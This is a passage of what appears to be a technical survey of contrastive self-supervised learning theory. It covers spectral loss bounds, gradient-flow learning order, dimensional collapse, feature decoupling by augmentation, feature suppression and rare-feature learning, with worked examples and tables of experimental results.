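For the two classes in the four-view example, $q = 0.1$, and $\beta = 0.89$ even for unrestricted encoders. The bound is 0.14, and the true error is zero. If every view is instead its own partner, the views no longer overlap. An unrestricted encoder can then separate views 1 and 2 without splitting any positive pair, so $\beta = 0$ and the bound is useless. But if the architecture can only produce functions that treat views 1 and 2 alike, and likewise 3 and 4, the bound is zero. In this extreme case the architecture already encodes the classes. The theorem requires weaker assumptions about the augmentations, but it also requires an architecture that suits the task.

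In a second version of the theorem, the required dimension depends on the number of functions that barely change between views, rather than the number of clusters, which can reduce it further. Consider inputs with 20 coordinates, each +1 or −1. Augmentation leaves three coordinates unchanged and shrinks the rest by random amounts. If the label is one of those three, a linear encoder with three dimensions is enough for a probe to predict it perfectly. An unrestricted encoder with as many as $2^{19}$ (about 524,000) dimensions can minimise the same loss and still leave a probe unable to do better than always predicting zero. HaoChen and Ma prove similar results for one-layer ReLU networks, where the label can depend on the unchanged coordinates in any way, and for convolutional networks, where an informative patch can appear anywhere in the input.

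They also estimated how many stable features real networks can produce on CIFAR-10. They trained four architectures to output a given number of uncorrelated features that differed as little as possible between views. They then measured the squared difference between views, on a scale where two unrelated photographs differ by about 2.

| Number of features | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Wide ResNet | Vision transformer |
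|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| 30 | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.163 | 0.138 | 0.168 |
| 300 | 0.521 | 0.459 | 0.340 | 0.389 |

Some increase is inevitable because the most stable features come first, so its size is more informative. If a view nearly always identifies its photograph, an unrestricted encoder could produce thousands of features that hardly change, but these networks did not produce even 300. The numbers are only upper limits on the smallest possible difference, because training may have missed better features.

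The theorem requires the number of dimensions to match the number of clusters or stable functions exactly. It does not cover the usual practice of using more dimensions than necessary, because a wider encoder may use the extra dimensions for irrelevant functions and omit some that the task needs. It also does not apply to InfoNCE. Because the theorem describes the best encoder in a class, it cannot explain why training the same architecture in two different ways can produce encoders of different quality.

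## In what order does gradient descent learn features?

Gradient descent starts from small random weights and learns some features much faster than others, so an encoder partway through training may contain only those learned fastest. If several encoders have the same loss, the order of learning can also determine which one training reaches.

### Learning times for the four views

The spectral contrastive loss is the simplest place to see this order. Apart from a constant, it equals $\|A - FF^\top\|_F^2$, where $A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix of the augmentation graph and $F$ has one row $\sqrt{p(x)}\,f(x)$ for each view. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If it can change every entry of $F$ freely, it follows

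$$\frac{dF}{dt} = 4\,(A - FF^\top)\,F.$$

Suppose that each column of $F$ starts as a small multiple $\sqrt{s_i}$ of a different unit eigenvector $v_i$ of $A$, with eigenvalue $\gamma_i$. Then $FF^\top v_i = s_i v_i$, so the column keeps its direction and only its size changes:

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = 8\,s_i\,(\gamma_i - s_i).$$

The squared strength $s_i$ grows exponentially at rate $8\gamma_i$ while it is small, then levels off at $\gamma_i$. It reaches half its final value at

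$$t = \frac{\log(\gamma_i/s_i(0) - 1)}{8\gamma_i}.$$

The eigenvalue matters far more than the starting strength, which appears only inside the logarithm. The table gives the times for the four-view example.

| Mode | Eigenvalue | Half strength, starting from $10^{-6}$ | Half strength, starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Difference between classes | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
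| Differences within a class (two modes) | 0.1 | 14.4 | 2.7 |

With four output dimensions and the smaller initialization, the encoder learns the classes first and the differences between their members much later. At $t = 5$, views of different classes are about 1.79 apart, while views of the same class are 0.02 apart. By the end of training, the distance within a class has grown to 0.89.

The calculation gives each view its own vector, so learning about one view does not affect another, unlike in a network with shared weights. It also uses the gradient over the whole population instead of a batch, lets the vectors have any length, and uses a loss other than InfoNCE. The aligned start is a milder assumption. While $F$ is tiny, the equation is close to $dF/dt = 4AF$, which multiplies the component along $v_i$ by $e^{4\gamma_i t}$, so the leading eigenvectors soon dominate a random start.

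### Stepwise learning

Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved a similar problem for a linear encoder $f(x) = Wx$ and a simplified version of the Barlow Twins loss. The loss is $\|W\Gamma W^\top - I\|_F^2$, where $\Gamma$ is the average of $xx'^\top$ over positive pairs, made symmetric. If $\gamma_i$ now denotes an eigenvalue of $\Gamma$ and $s_i$ the matching eigenvalue of $W\Gamma W^\top$, an aligned start gives

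$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = 8\gamma_i\,s_i\,(1-s_i).$$

The early growth rate has the same form as before, but every mode now levels off at 1. A weak mode takes longer to learn but ends up as strong as the others, whereas under the spectral loss it stays weak.

This loss has many minimisers, because any $d$ eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues can reduce it to zero. Suppose the input for each of the four views is a vector of four numbers with a 1 in the view's own position and 0 elsewhere, so that $\Gamma = A/4$, and let $d = 2$. One encoder built from the constant and class modes and another built from the two modes within classes both have zero loss. The first separates the classes, but the second puts views 1 and 2 at opposite corners of a square and views 3 and 4 at the other two, so no line separates the classes. Training from small initial weights reaches the first encoder because its modes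 grow faster. This encoder also has the smallest weights of any zero-loss solution, with a sum of squares of 9, compared with 80 for the second encoder.

Simon and colleagues proved the formula for an aligned initialization and gave an informal derivation for small random initializations. To check it, they trained a model with ten output dimensions on crops of 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. The loss fell in separate steps at the predicted times, and each step added one dimension to the embedding.

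Their theory does not cover SimCLR or VICReg. Most common losses have a similar form when expanded around zero, but SimCLR's loss uses vectors of length one, however small the weights are. Simon and colleagues therefore tested both methods, along with Barlow Twins, by training a ResNet-50 on STL-10. From a small initialisation, all three showed clear steps, which also appeared in the layers before the projection head. With standard settings the steps blurred, and several dimensions sometimes grew together, but at any moment most dimensions had either finished growing or barely started. Simon and colleagues did not immediately see steps with BYOL.

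The experiments are stronger evidence for the stepwise pattern than for the theory's account of which features come first. That account requires a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, which a real network may not have.

### When does a wide network behave like a fixed kernel?

A step that changes a network's output on one input usually changes its output on others, because the inputs share weights. For an encoder with one output, the neural tangent kernel measures this effect:

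$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x)^\top\,\nabla_w f(x').$$

In a very wide network, slight changes to many weights are enough to change the output, so $K$ can stay almost constant during training. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and the linear solution of Simon and colleagues applies. *When can we Approximate Wide Contrastive Models with Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) bounds how far individual weights move, assuming limits on the inputs, the slope of the activation function and the derivative of the loss.

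The kernel can make gradient descent learn features in order even when the augmentation graph does not. If each of the four views is paired only with itself, $A$ is the identity matrix, every eigenvalue is 1 and all four modes reach half strength at $t = 1.7$. If the network's kernel $K$ is 1 between a view and itself, 0.5 between two views of the same class and 0 otherwise, the equation becomes $dF/dt = 4K(A-FF^\top)F$. The constant and class modes then reach half strength at $t = 1.2$ and the modes within classes at $t = 3.5$. If the encoder has only two dimensions, it learns the constant and class modes and never learns the others.

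Saunshi and colleagues raised the problem that views of different photographs may hardly overlap, in which case useful and useless encoders can fit the graph equally well. One answer is that the architecture determines which of them is learned. Simon and colleagues show that, in the kernel version of their model, training from a small initialization reaches the zero-loss encoder with the smallest kernel norm. But this favours encoders that separate the classes only if the kernel assigns high similarity to members of the same class.

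Real networks do not stay close to their initial kernels. For the ResNets, predictions from the kernel at initialisation matched the learned embeddings poorly. Predictions from the kernel after training captured a little over half of the space spanned by the learned embeddings, well above chance. This suggests that the kernel description is partly right, but the after-training kernel cannot be used to predict the features in advance, because computing it requires the trained network.

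One can also prove that training succeeds when the network is very wide. *About contrastive unsupervised representation learning for classification and its convergence* (Merad, Yu and colleagues, 2020) does this for a deep ReLU network trained on $n$ fixed triplets, each with one negative. Gradient descent brings the total training loss below a target $\epsilon$ in a polynomial number of steps if all the inputs are at least a distance $\delta$ apart and the width is at least a certain polynomial in $n$, the depth and $1/\delta$.

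The theorem does not cover training with fresh augmentations at each step, as in SimCLR, or data in which an input appears in more than one triplet. It also assumes that the length of every output stays between two constants during training. If the upper bound is $C$, the loss on a triplet cannot fall below $\log(1+e^{-2C^2})$, which is 0.13 nats for $C = 1$, so the target loss cannot be arbitrarily small, contrary to the theorem's statement. Merad and colleagues state that their result concerns only the training loss, so it gives no guarantee for new data or for classification.

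### Two causes of dimensional collapse

Some directions may never grow, or may grow so slowly that they contribute almost nothing. The result is dimensional collapse, in which the embeddings occupy fewer dimensions than they could. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) reports this in a SimCLR network trained on ImageNet. Negatives kept the embeddings from shrinking to a point, but the variance was close to zero along some of the 128 dimensions.

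Their first explanation is strong augmentation. For a linear encoder with one layer, InfoNCE gives the gradient flow

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \Sigma_{\text{items}} - \Sigma_{\text{views}}.$$

The first matrix measures how much items differ from each other along each direction, and the second measures how much two views of the same item differ. Both contain weights from the softmax. If $X$ stays fixed, the solution is $W(0)\,e^{Xt}$, and the encoder loses every direction in which $X$ has a negative eigenvalue. This can be useful because augmentation changes the data most along those directions.

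Negative eigenvalues are harder to produce than the explanation suggests. If both views receive the same kind of random alteration, the difference between two items already includes that variation. With equal softmax weights and many samples, $\Sigma_{\text{items}}$ is at least as large as $\Sigma_{\text{views}}$ in every direction. Jing and colleagues' simulation strengthens the augmentation while holding the variation between items fixed, which amounts to altering only one view. When both views are altered, this kind of collapse requires the softmax to give similar negatives more weight, which can reduce $\Sigma_{\text{items}}$.

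The second cause can operate even when $X$ has only positive eigenvalues. It requires at least two layers, $f(x) = W_2W_1x$. Jing and colleagues show that the layers tend to align, so that each direction has one strength $\sigma_1$ in the first layer and one strength $\sigma_2$ in the second. These obey

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = q\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = q\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2,$$

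where $q$ is the value of $X$ along that direction. Each layer's growth depends on the strength of the other, so strong directions pull ahead. Take two directions with $q = 1$, combined strengths $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ of 0.1 and 0.05, and equal strengths in the two layers. By $t = 4.5$, the combined strengths are 1.00 and 0.09. In a single layer both would have grown by the same factor, and the ratio would still be 2. The weaker direction has not shrunk, but it now makes up a much smaller part of the embedding.

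This account suggests that training with a projection head and then discarding it may help because the collapse happens in the head instead of the encoder. Without a head, the encoder's 2,048-dimensional output collapsed. Jing and colleagues also predicted that a linear head only needs to be a low-rank diagonal matrix. Their method, DirectCLR, implements such a head by applying the loss to a fixed subset of the encoder's outputs. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet after 100 passes through the data.

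| Between the encoder and the loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.5% |
| Orthogonal matrix | 52.2% |
| Trainable linear layer | 61.1% |
| Fixed low-rank diagonal matrix (DirectCLR) | 62.7% |
| Two-layer nonlinear head | 66.5% |

The simple matrix did slightly better than a trainable linear layer, as Jing and colleagues expected from their theory. The nonlinear head did better still, and they acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain how it prevents collapse. The dimension of the representation is now also used as a practical diagnostic. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) cites later work in which the degree of collapse was a good proxy for downstream performance.

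### Linear networks and principal components

Tian (2022), in *Understanding Deep Contrastive Learning via Coordinate-wise Optimization*, extends the analysis to linear networks of any depth. The starting point is that one step of gradient descent on InfoNCE is also a step of gradient ascent on

$$\mathcal E = \frac12\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}\Big(\|z_i - z_j\|^2 - \|z_i - z_i'\|^2\Big),$$

with the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ held fixed during the step. Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the embeddings of two views of item $i$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the softmax weight of negative $j$, which is largest for the closest negatives.

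For a linear encoder, $\mathcal E$ equals $\frac12\mathrm{tr}(WXW^\top)$, with the same kind of matrix $X$ as before. If the rows of $W$ must be orthonormal, maximising this expression is principal component analysis (PCA) with $X$ in place of the usual covariance matrix. This substitution can help when the data are noisy. *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning* (2021) finds that, in a linear setting, randomly masking parts of the input can remove the effect of noise on the diagonal of the covariance matrix, whereas ordinary PCA would keep it.

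Trained networks have no such constraint on $W$. Tian instead fixes the overall size of each layer's weight matrix, as common normalisation layers do, and proves that almost every local maximum is then global. At these maxima every layer has rank one, so the network keeps only the leading eigenvector of $X$, and "equivalent to PCA" here means PCA with one component rather than $d$. The theorem requires the product of the later layers to have a distinct largest eigenvalue, and Tian gives a counterexample where it does not.

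One direction is enough for the four views, and with equal weights it is the difference between the classes. Ten classes at the corners of a simplex need nine dimensions. One direction is also a poor solution for SimCLR, because an encoder that outputs unit vectors in one dimension has only two points to use. At $\tau = 1$ and with 250 candidates, dividing the items evenly between those points gives a loss of about 4.96, compared with a lower limit of 4.52.

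Much of the discrepancy comes from the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which change at every step in real training. Items that land on the same point then repel each other more strongly, which can push them apart along new directions. Tian acknowledges that changing weights might prevent a rank-one solution and leaves open how they interact with the network. Some of the paper's experiments suggest that the changes matter. After 500 passes on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 73.6% accuracy with a constant-weight loss and 87.9% with InfoNCE. The analysis also leaves out nonlinearity, which *Understanding the Role of Nonlinearity in Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning* (Tian, 2022) shows can let different units learn different patterns.

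### Do the dynamics select separable solutions?

*Dynamics Over Landscape* (Calder and Lee, 2026; first posted in 2025) starts from the observation, also made by Saunshi and colleagues, that an encoder that mixes up the classes can have the same loss as one that separates them. Calder and Lee conclude that the loss alone cannot explain why contrastive learning finds classes.

They also claim that encoders which gather the data at a few symmetric points are stable local minima, even when different classes share a point. The proof only covers moving all members of a cluster together, so it does not rule out lowering the loss by splitting the cluster. Suppose the items are divided equally between two opposite points. The limiting loss falls steadily as half of each group moves one way and half the other, until the four halves occupy the corners of a square. The total decrease is 0.19 nats at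 $\tau = 1$. Such clusters are therefore not local minima, but the point about equal losses still holds.

Their main theorem concerns how two classes come apart. The encoder has a single output, the loss uses squared distances instead of cosines, and all features start close to zero. Let $v_c$ be a unit vector with equal positive entries for views in one class and equal negative entries for views in the other. The important quantity is

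$$\delta = \min_t\; v_c^\top K(t)\,v_c,$$

which measures how strongly the kernel amplifies a difference between the classes. Unlike the wide-network theories, this one lets $K$ change during training. If $\delta$ is large enough, the difference between the class averages grows exponentially and overtakes the total spread within the classes. A few outliers may still overlap.

When the features are near zero, the loss pushes apart the average embeddings of individual items and has no term for classes. Calder and Lee replace item averages with class averages by assuming that augmentations connect the members of each class and that the encoder varies little along those connections. The theorem also requires the classes to separate before the small-feature approximation stops holding. If the features start with a total length of at most 0.02, the proof's constants require $\delta$ to be at least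 82% of the upper limit on the kernel's largest eigenvalue, even when all the initial variation is between classes.

In the experiments, $\delta$ rose sharply before the classes separated, whether the data were two concentric rings, CIFAR-10 photographs of dogs and boats, solutions of the heat equation, or positive and negative film reviews. The timing fits the theory but does not establish that the rise in $\delta$ caused the separation, since changes in the network's weights could produce both. Calder and Lee do not explain why training increases $\delta$, and they name this as the main question for future work.

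Another experiment, on three concentric rings of points, shows how augmentations affect which clusters an encoder finds and how long it takes to find them. When points could be rotated by any angle, the encoder found three clusters in fewer than 1,000 steps. When rotations were limited to 45°, it took about 2,500. When rotations kept each point within its own half of the ring, it found six clusters. The loss alone explains the number of clusters, because an encoder invariant to full rotations must map each ring to one point, while one invariant to rotations within half-rings can separate the halves. The dynamics help explain why weaker connections between points take longer to have an effect.

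### What early stopping can explain

If useful features grow first, stopping before the others appear could partly explain why the representation is useful. In the four-view example, stopping at $t = 5$ would give an encoder whose output barely varies within a class. That could help a classifier with few labelled examples, or a similarity search meant to return members of the same class. It would make no difference to a linear probe with unlimited labels, which separates the classes perfectly both at $t = 5$ and at the end of training. Limiting the number of dimensions can have a similar effect without early stopping, because the first modes to grow fill the available dimensions.

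In the example, the features learned fastest match the labels because the augmentations link views of the same class, or because the kernel assigns those views high similarity. Early stopping does not explain this match. If the task were instead to tell view 1 from view 2, stopping early would discard most of the useful signal. No stopping time would favour one mode over another if all the modes grew at the same rate.

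There is also little sign that real encoders succeed because training stops early. Features that improved late in training still helped the classifier in Tian's experiments with InfoNCE and a ResNet-18, where extending training from 100 to 500 passes raised probe accuracy from 84.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.5% to 83.7% on STL-10.

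## How do nonlinear networks separate useful features from noise?

Gradient descent first learns the features that positive pairs share most strongly, and these may not be useful. For example, two views of a dog photograph can share a colour cast as well as the dog. In *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, Wen and Li (2021) studied a model in which noise makes up nearly all of every input. They proved that a one-layer network trained with InfoNCE learns the useful features if the augmentation is suitable, but learns almost only noise if there is no augmentation.

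### Sparse features in dense noise

In this model, an input with $D$ coordinates is

$$x = Mz + \xi.$$

The useful features are the $J$ columns of $M$, which are orthonormal and each spread over many coordinates. Each entry of $z$ is 1 or −1 if the corresponding feature is present and 0 otherwise, and few features are present at once. The noise $\xi$ is Gaussian and independent across coordinates, each with variance $\sigma^2$.

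If there are 1,000 features in 100,000 coordinates, each feature is present with probability $a = 0.002$, and the noise $\xi$ has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.004$ in each coordinate, then an input contains two features on average. The squared length of $Mz$ is therefore about 2, while that of $\xi$ is about 400. But the noise is spread evenly across all directions, so its standard deviation along any one feature is only 0.06, while a feature that is present has magnitude 1. A unit whose weights point along a feature can therefore detect it easily.

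A linear classifier still struggles, even if it knows $M$. Suppose the label is the sign of a sum of all the entries of $z$, each with weight 1 or −1. The sum has variance 2, but reading all 1,000 directions adds noise with variance 4. Setting small responses to zero before adding them up removes almost all of this noise. Wen and Li's network can do so because each of its $d$ outputs has the form

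$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x - b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-w^\top x - b),$$

which is zero unless $w^\top x$ is above the threshold $b$ or below $-b$.

### Augmentation as decoupling

The augmentation, called RandomMask, splits the coordinates at random into two halves. One view keeps the first half and the other view keeps the second, with the remaining coordinates set to zero and the kept ones doubled. Training starts with tiny weights and $b = 0$, so each unit is linear at first. The negatives cancel on average, and the weights follow

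$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \mathbb{E}\big[x^+ (x^{++})^\top\big]\,w,$$

where $x^+$ and $x^{++}$ are the two views.

If the views are identical, this matrix is $aMM^\top + \sigma^2 I$. In the example, weights grow at rate 0.006 along a feature and 0.004 along a noise direction. This gives features a small advantage, but noise directions start with 99% of each unit's squared length. In the theorem, the advantage vanishes as $J$ grows, because $\sigma^2/a$ is of order $\sqrt{\log J}/\log\log J$. This ratio grows so slowly that, with all constants set to 1, it is only 1.4 for a million features.

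With RandomMask, no coordinate appears in both views, so the diagonal of the matrix is zero. This removes the independent noise, which contributes only to the diagonal. The features remain in the other entries, and the matrix is close to $aMM^\top$. The feature weights now grow at rate 0.002, while the noise weights stay constant. Wen and Li call this feature decoupling.

The augmentation has to suit the noise. RandomMask would also decouple a useful feature that occupied a single coordinate, and it would not remove a colour cast, which affects every pixel in the same way and is therefore visible in both halves of the picture.

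### How units come to specialise

The linear phase raises a unit's weights on all the features by the same factor, so it separates the features from noise but not from one another. By the end of this phase, the features account for at least half of the squared length of every unit's weight vector.

Wen and Li then raise the threshold $b$ to $\sqrt{2\log J/J}$ times the length of $w$, which for 1,000 features is about 3.7 times a unit's typical weight on a feature. By chance, a few units start with a larger weight than this on one feature. Such a "lucky" unit turns on whenever its feature is present, so that feature still contributes fully to the gradient. The unit's other features are too weak to turn it on, and their weights fall behind. Growth stops when the push from negatives that share the anchor's features balances the pull from the positive.

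The theorem covers networks with $J^{1.01}$ units and a number of negatives polynomial in $J$. As $J$ grows, the average training loss tends to zero, each unit responds strongly to only a bounded number of features, and every feature has at least one unit that responds strongly to it alone. A linear probe then needs about $J^{1.001}$ labelled examples to predict the sign label with an error that tends to zero.

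Without augmentation the contrastive loss also tends to zero, but the representation of an input points in almost the same direction as the representation of its noise alone. No number of labels then makes the probe useful. (The published corollary has the probe's accuracy tending to zero. That cannot be right, since reversing the answers of such a classifier would make it almost perfect.)

These results are for very large $J$. With 1,000 features and about 1,070 units, each feature would start with only about 0.2 lucky units on average. The proof also assumes fresh data at every step, output vectors of any length, and thresholds that the experimenter raises by hand. In Wen and Li's simulations, the thresholds rose on their own with augmentation and fell without it, which makes the last assumption less arbitrary.

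Their experiments on CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern. Without augmentation, the networks learned dense patterns with no visible meaning. Cropping alone produced some meaningful features but left mixtures of colours, and adding colour distortion gave clear edges and shapes. It also made the units of an AlexNet, an early convolutional network, respond to fewer images. This fits the account of decoupling well, since colour distortion can remove a shared colour that cropping leaves in place. But the evidence consists of pictures of learned features and counts of active units, and does not establish that photographs resemble the model.

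### Why linear units all learn the same thing

Wen and Li's units specialise with the help of thresholds, and Tian shows that an ordinary ReLU can have a similar effect. In a one-layer linear network, by contrast, every unit converges to the leading eigenvector of the matrix $X$ from the last section, so extra units are duplicates.

A ReLU unit responds only to inputs for which $w^\top x$ is positive. Its matrix $A(w)$ therefore depends on its own weights, and many different vectors can each be the leading eigenvector of their own matrix. Suppose the inputs are sums of independent, orthogonal features, each present with probability $q$ and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If a unit points along one feature, and the inputs it blocks are counted as zero, the inputs have variance $(1-q)^2$ in that direction and $q$ in the direction of every other feature. The unit's direction is then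 the leading eigenvector if $q$ is below 0.38. A unit can therefore settle on any one of many rare features, provided that $A(w)$ does not change too quickly near that feature's direction.

Which feature a unit learns depends on its initial weights, and nothing in this model makes two units learn different features. A network therefore usually needs more units than features to learn them all. If each unit learned one of 20 features at random, covering all 20 would take 72 units on average. Tian tentatively offers this as a reason larger networks do better.

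In a two-layer network, the upper layer also influences what the lower layer learns, favouring local patterns that help distinguish the global ones. Tian tested this on sequences of ten symbols. Each of 40 templates fixed the symbols at five positions and left the rest random, and two sequences from the same template formed a positive pair. When several symbols mattered at each position, ReLU networks recovered those symbols better than linear networks did. Adding units improved the ReLU networks but hardly changed the linear ones. When only one symbol mattered at each position, linear networks did well, and ReLU networks needed many extra units to match them.

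The units in Tian's one-layer examples learn the right features without augmentation because the examples contain no dense noise. Nonlinearity lets different units learn different features, but augmentation is needed to determine which features are worth learning.

### What changes without negatives?

Much of the work on SimSiam and BYOL, which train without negatives, studies how they avoid collapse, as if avoiding it were enough to make an encoder good. *Contrasting the landscape of contrastive and non-contrastive learning* (Pokle, Tian and colleagues, 2022) tests this assumption in the sparse-feature model.

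In the simplest case there is no noise, every input contains exactly one feature, and each feature is a single coordinate. With two features, the ideal encoder maps them to $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. A second encoder might map them to $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both views of an input agree perfectly whenever the masks leave the feature in place, so a loss without negatives is equally low for both encoders. A contrastive loss penalises the second encoder because its outputs for the two features have a similarity of 0.96. Pokle and colleagues prove the general version for ReLU encoders whose weight matrices have columns of unit length. Every such matrix with positive entries minimises the loss without negatives, but only the ideal encoder, up to the order of its outputs, minimises the contrastive loss.

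A minimum is "bad" here if it mixes features within a unit. In the two-feature example, a linear probe could undo the mixing exactly because the two vectors are not parallel. The theorem therefore shows that positives alone do not determine the features, which is weaker than showing that the representation is useless. Mixing would do more harm if there were noise and the vectors were nearly parallel.

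Training did not avoid the mixed solutions. Pokle and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest unit, and reported the lowest value. When each feature was present 20% of the time, this value was 0.90 for a simplified SimCLR and 0.45 for a simplified SimSiam. Encoders trained without negatives could succeed if they started close to the true features and had either a linear prediction layer on one branch or weights rescaled after every step. The prediction layer alone was not enough when training started from random weights.

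The gap does not appear on photographs, where SimSiam and SimCLR were about equally accurate in the comparison by HaoChen and colleagues. Either deeper networks avoid the mixed solutions or mixing barely lowers the accuracy of a linear probe.

### Randomness in training

Most of these analyses use the average gradient, but real training estimates it from a batch, and the estimation error can hide a weak feature. Meng and Wang (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Nonlinear Contrastive Learning Model in the High Dimensional Limit*, keep this error in their analysis by letting the input dimension grow while the learning rate $\eta$ and the batch size $m$ stay fixed. Their network has a single unit, and its loss rewards agreement between views without negatives, so it is closer to SimSiam than to InfoNCE.

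The unit starts with almost no correlation with any feature. Whether it can leave this state depends on the feature's variance and not on the rest of its distribution. For a unit that squares its input and for views without added noise, their equations give the condition

$$\text{variance of the feature} \;>\; 1 + \frac{10\,\eta}{m},$$

where 1 is the variance of the background noise. With exact gradients, any feature stronger than the background would be learnable. With a batch of 100 and $\eta = 1$ in their units, a feature with variance 1.1 is on the borderline.

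A unit's random starting point also affects which feature it learns. In one example, the data had two features: a Gaussian one with variance 1.2, and one with variance 1.1 but more extreme values. The unit always learned just one of them, and a larger set of starting points led to the feature with more extreme values, although ordering by eigenvalue would have favoured the Gaussian one.

Adding independent noise to the two views made the learned feature less accurate, but adding moderate noise with opposite signs made it more accurate by reducing the variance of the gradient. RandomMask is similar to adding opposite-sign noise, because it subtracts from one view whatever it adds to the other.

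### When an easy feature displaces a useful one

When augmentation leaves several features intact, learning one can keep the encoder from learning another. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, using a linear encoder and the spectral contrastive loss. Their inputs contain a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), one of many irrelevant features such as a grassy background, and noise.

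Irrelevant features can displace the class feature if the encoder has too few outputs, a failure called feature suppression. Suppose that two background features have variances of 0.8 and 0.7 and the class feature has a variance of 0.5. An encoder with three outputs uses one for a constant and two for the backgrounds. Some encoders with equally low training loss keep the class feature, but the one with the smallest weights drops it entirely.

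More outputs solve this version of the problem. Xue and colleagues added a channel holding one random bit to each CIFAR-100 photograph. Increasing a ResNet-18's width from 4 to 128 raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 11.7% to 38.5%. But widening changes more than the number of outputs, so the experiment does not show that the extra outputs caused the gain, as they do in the theorem.

Adding outputs cannot help if the irrelevant features are numerous enough to identify every example and the augmentation disturbs the class feature more than it disturbs them. The encoder can then match views perfectly without the class feature, and using it would only make the views differ. This may have happened in the video experiment of Tian and colleagues, where a shared background almost completely displaced the digit in the learned representation. As before, the remedy is decoupling, here with an augmentation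 that changes the background.

Labels can cause the opposite failure. In supervised contrastive training, any two examples of a class form a positive pair, so the loss is lowest when all training images of dogs map to one point. An encoder can achieve this and still map new images of fluffy and smooth-haired dogs to different points, if it uses the noise in each training image to cancel the difference between the two subclasses. The cancellation fails on new images because their noise is different. However, this solution needs larger weights, and the solution with the smallest weights ignores the subclass altogether, which is called class collapse.

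Training seems to move towards that solution. When Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with only 20 broad labels, accuracy on the 100 finer classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy on the broad classes kept rising. Stopping early would have preserved useful features here, unlike in the self-supervised runs of the last section. They conjecture that gradient descent is biased towards simple solutions, which makes the network unlearn the finer classes, but have not proved it.

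Training on the sum of the supervised and self-supervised losses counteracts both failures. It raised accuracy on the finer CIFAR-100 classes from 26.1% to 41.4%, and on digits with added random bits from 61.2% to 79.4%. However, it requires labels, which self-supervised training is meant to avoid. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio embeddings, cites two remedies from 2024 that don't need labels. One draws an anchor's negatives from the anchor's own cluster, so the model can't separate them from the anchor using an easy feature that the cluster shares. The other adds a reconstruction objective.

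### Rare features

A network can also fail to learn a useful feature because the feature is rare. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse-feature model to sequences of tokens, features that differ in frequency, and a network with one attention layer followed by units like those of Wen and Li. It assumes that the two members of a positive pair share their features but have independent noise, whereas Wen and Li derive this decoupling from augmentation.

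Training goes through the same phases, but weights on a feature grow in proportion to its frequency, and rare features end with smaller weights. Let $r$ be the frequency of the most common feature divided by that of the rarest. The theorem guarantees that a fraction $J^{-r^2}$ of the units is devoted to each feature alone, and limits the number of features that one unit mixes to the order of $J^{1-1/r^2}$. For $J = 1{,}000$ features of equal frequency, the guaranteed fraction is one unit in 1,000. For $r = 2$, it falls to one in a trillion, and the limit on features per unit rises from about 1 to about 180.

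Liao and colleagues conclude that imbalance reduces specialisation and makes larger networks necessary, but the bounds do not quite establish that, because a weaker guarantee doesn't mean that fewer units specialise. A factor of two in frequency is also mild compared with real data, and for $r = 100$ the guarantee is meaningless.

The remedy comes from earlier empirical work. At each step the program temporarily switches off the units with the smallest weights, computes the loss without them, and then updates all the units. Units for rare features have small weights, so the program switches them off most often. Inputs that contain those features have a higher loss and influence the update more. The proof assumes that only units for the rarest feature are switched off and that all other features have similar weights. The table gives linear-probe results on datasets whose largest class is up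 to 256 times the size of the smallest. The gap is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the most common fifth of the classes and the rarest fifth.

| Dataset and imbalance | Accuracy | Accuracy with pruning | Gap | Gap with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 90.9% | 91.5% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 to 1 | 74.2% | 81.3% | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 to 1 | 47.1% | 54.9% | 7.1 | 4.4 |
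| ImageNet, 256 to 1 | 63.2% | 65.1% | 8.5 | 7.2 |

Pruning helps in every row, but the theory's explanation, that it strengthens rare features, cannot fully account for the result on imbalanced CIFAR-10. Accuracy there rose by seven points while the gap barely changed, so common classes must have gained about as much as rare ones.

### From shallow networks to large models

All these proofs concern networks with one or two layers and inputs that are sums of features. In photographs, however, objects hide one another and parts form wholes. Wen and Li expect that a realistic model would need a hierarchy of features and a deeper network. Liao and colleagues expect that other architectures may need fundamentally different derivations.

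The results about individual units are the hardest to transfer to SimCLR. In the networks of Wen and Li, the nonlinearity is the last operation before the loss, which distinguishes the individual outputs from other directions in the output space. SimCLR's projection head ends in a linear layer. Rotating its outputs leaves their dot products unchanged, so the loss does not favour outputs that each represent one feature. Units would have to specialise in earlier layers, which these theorems do not cover.

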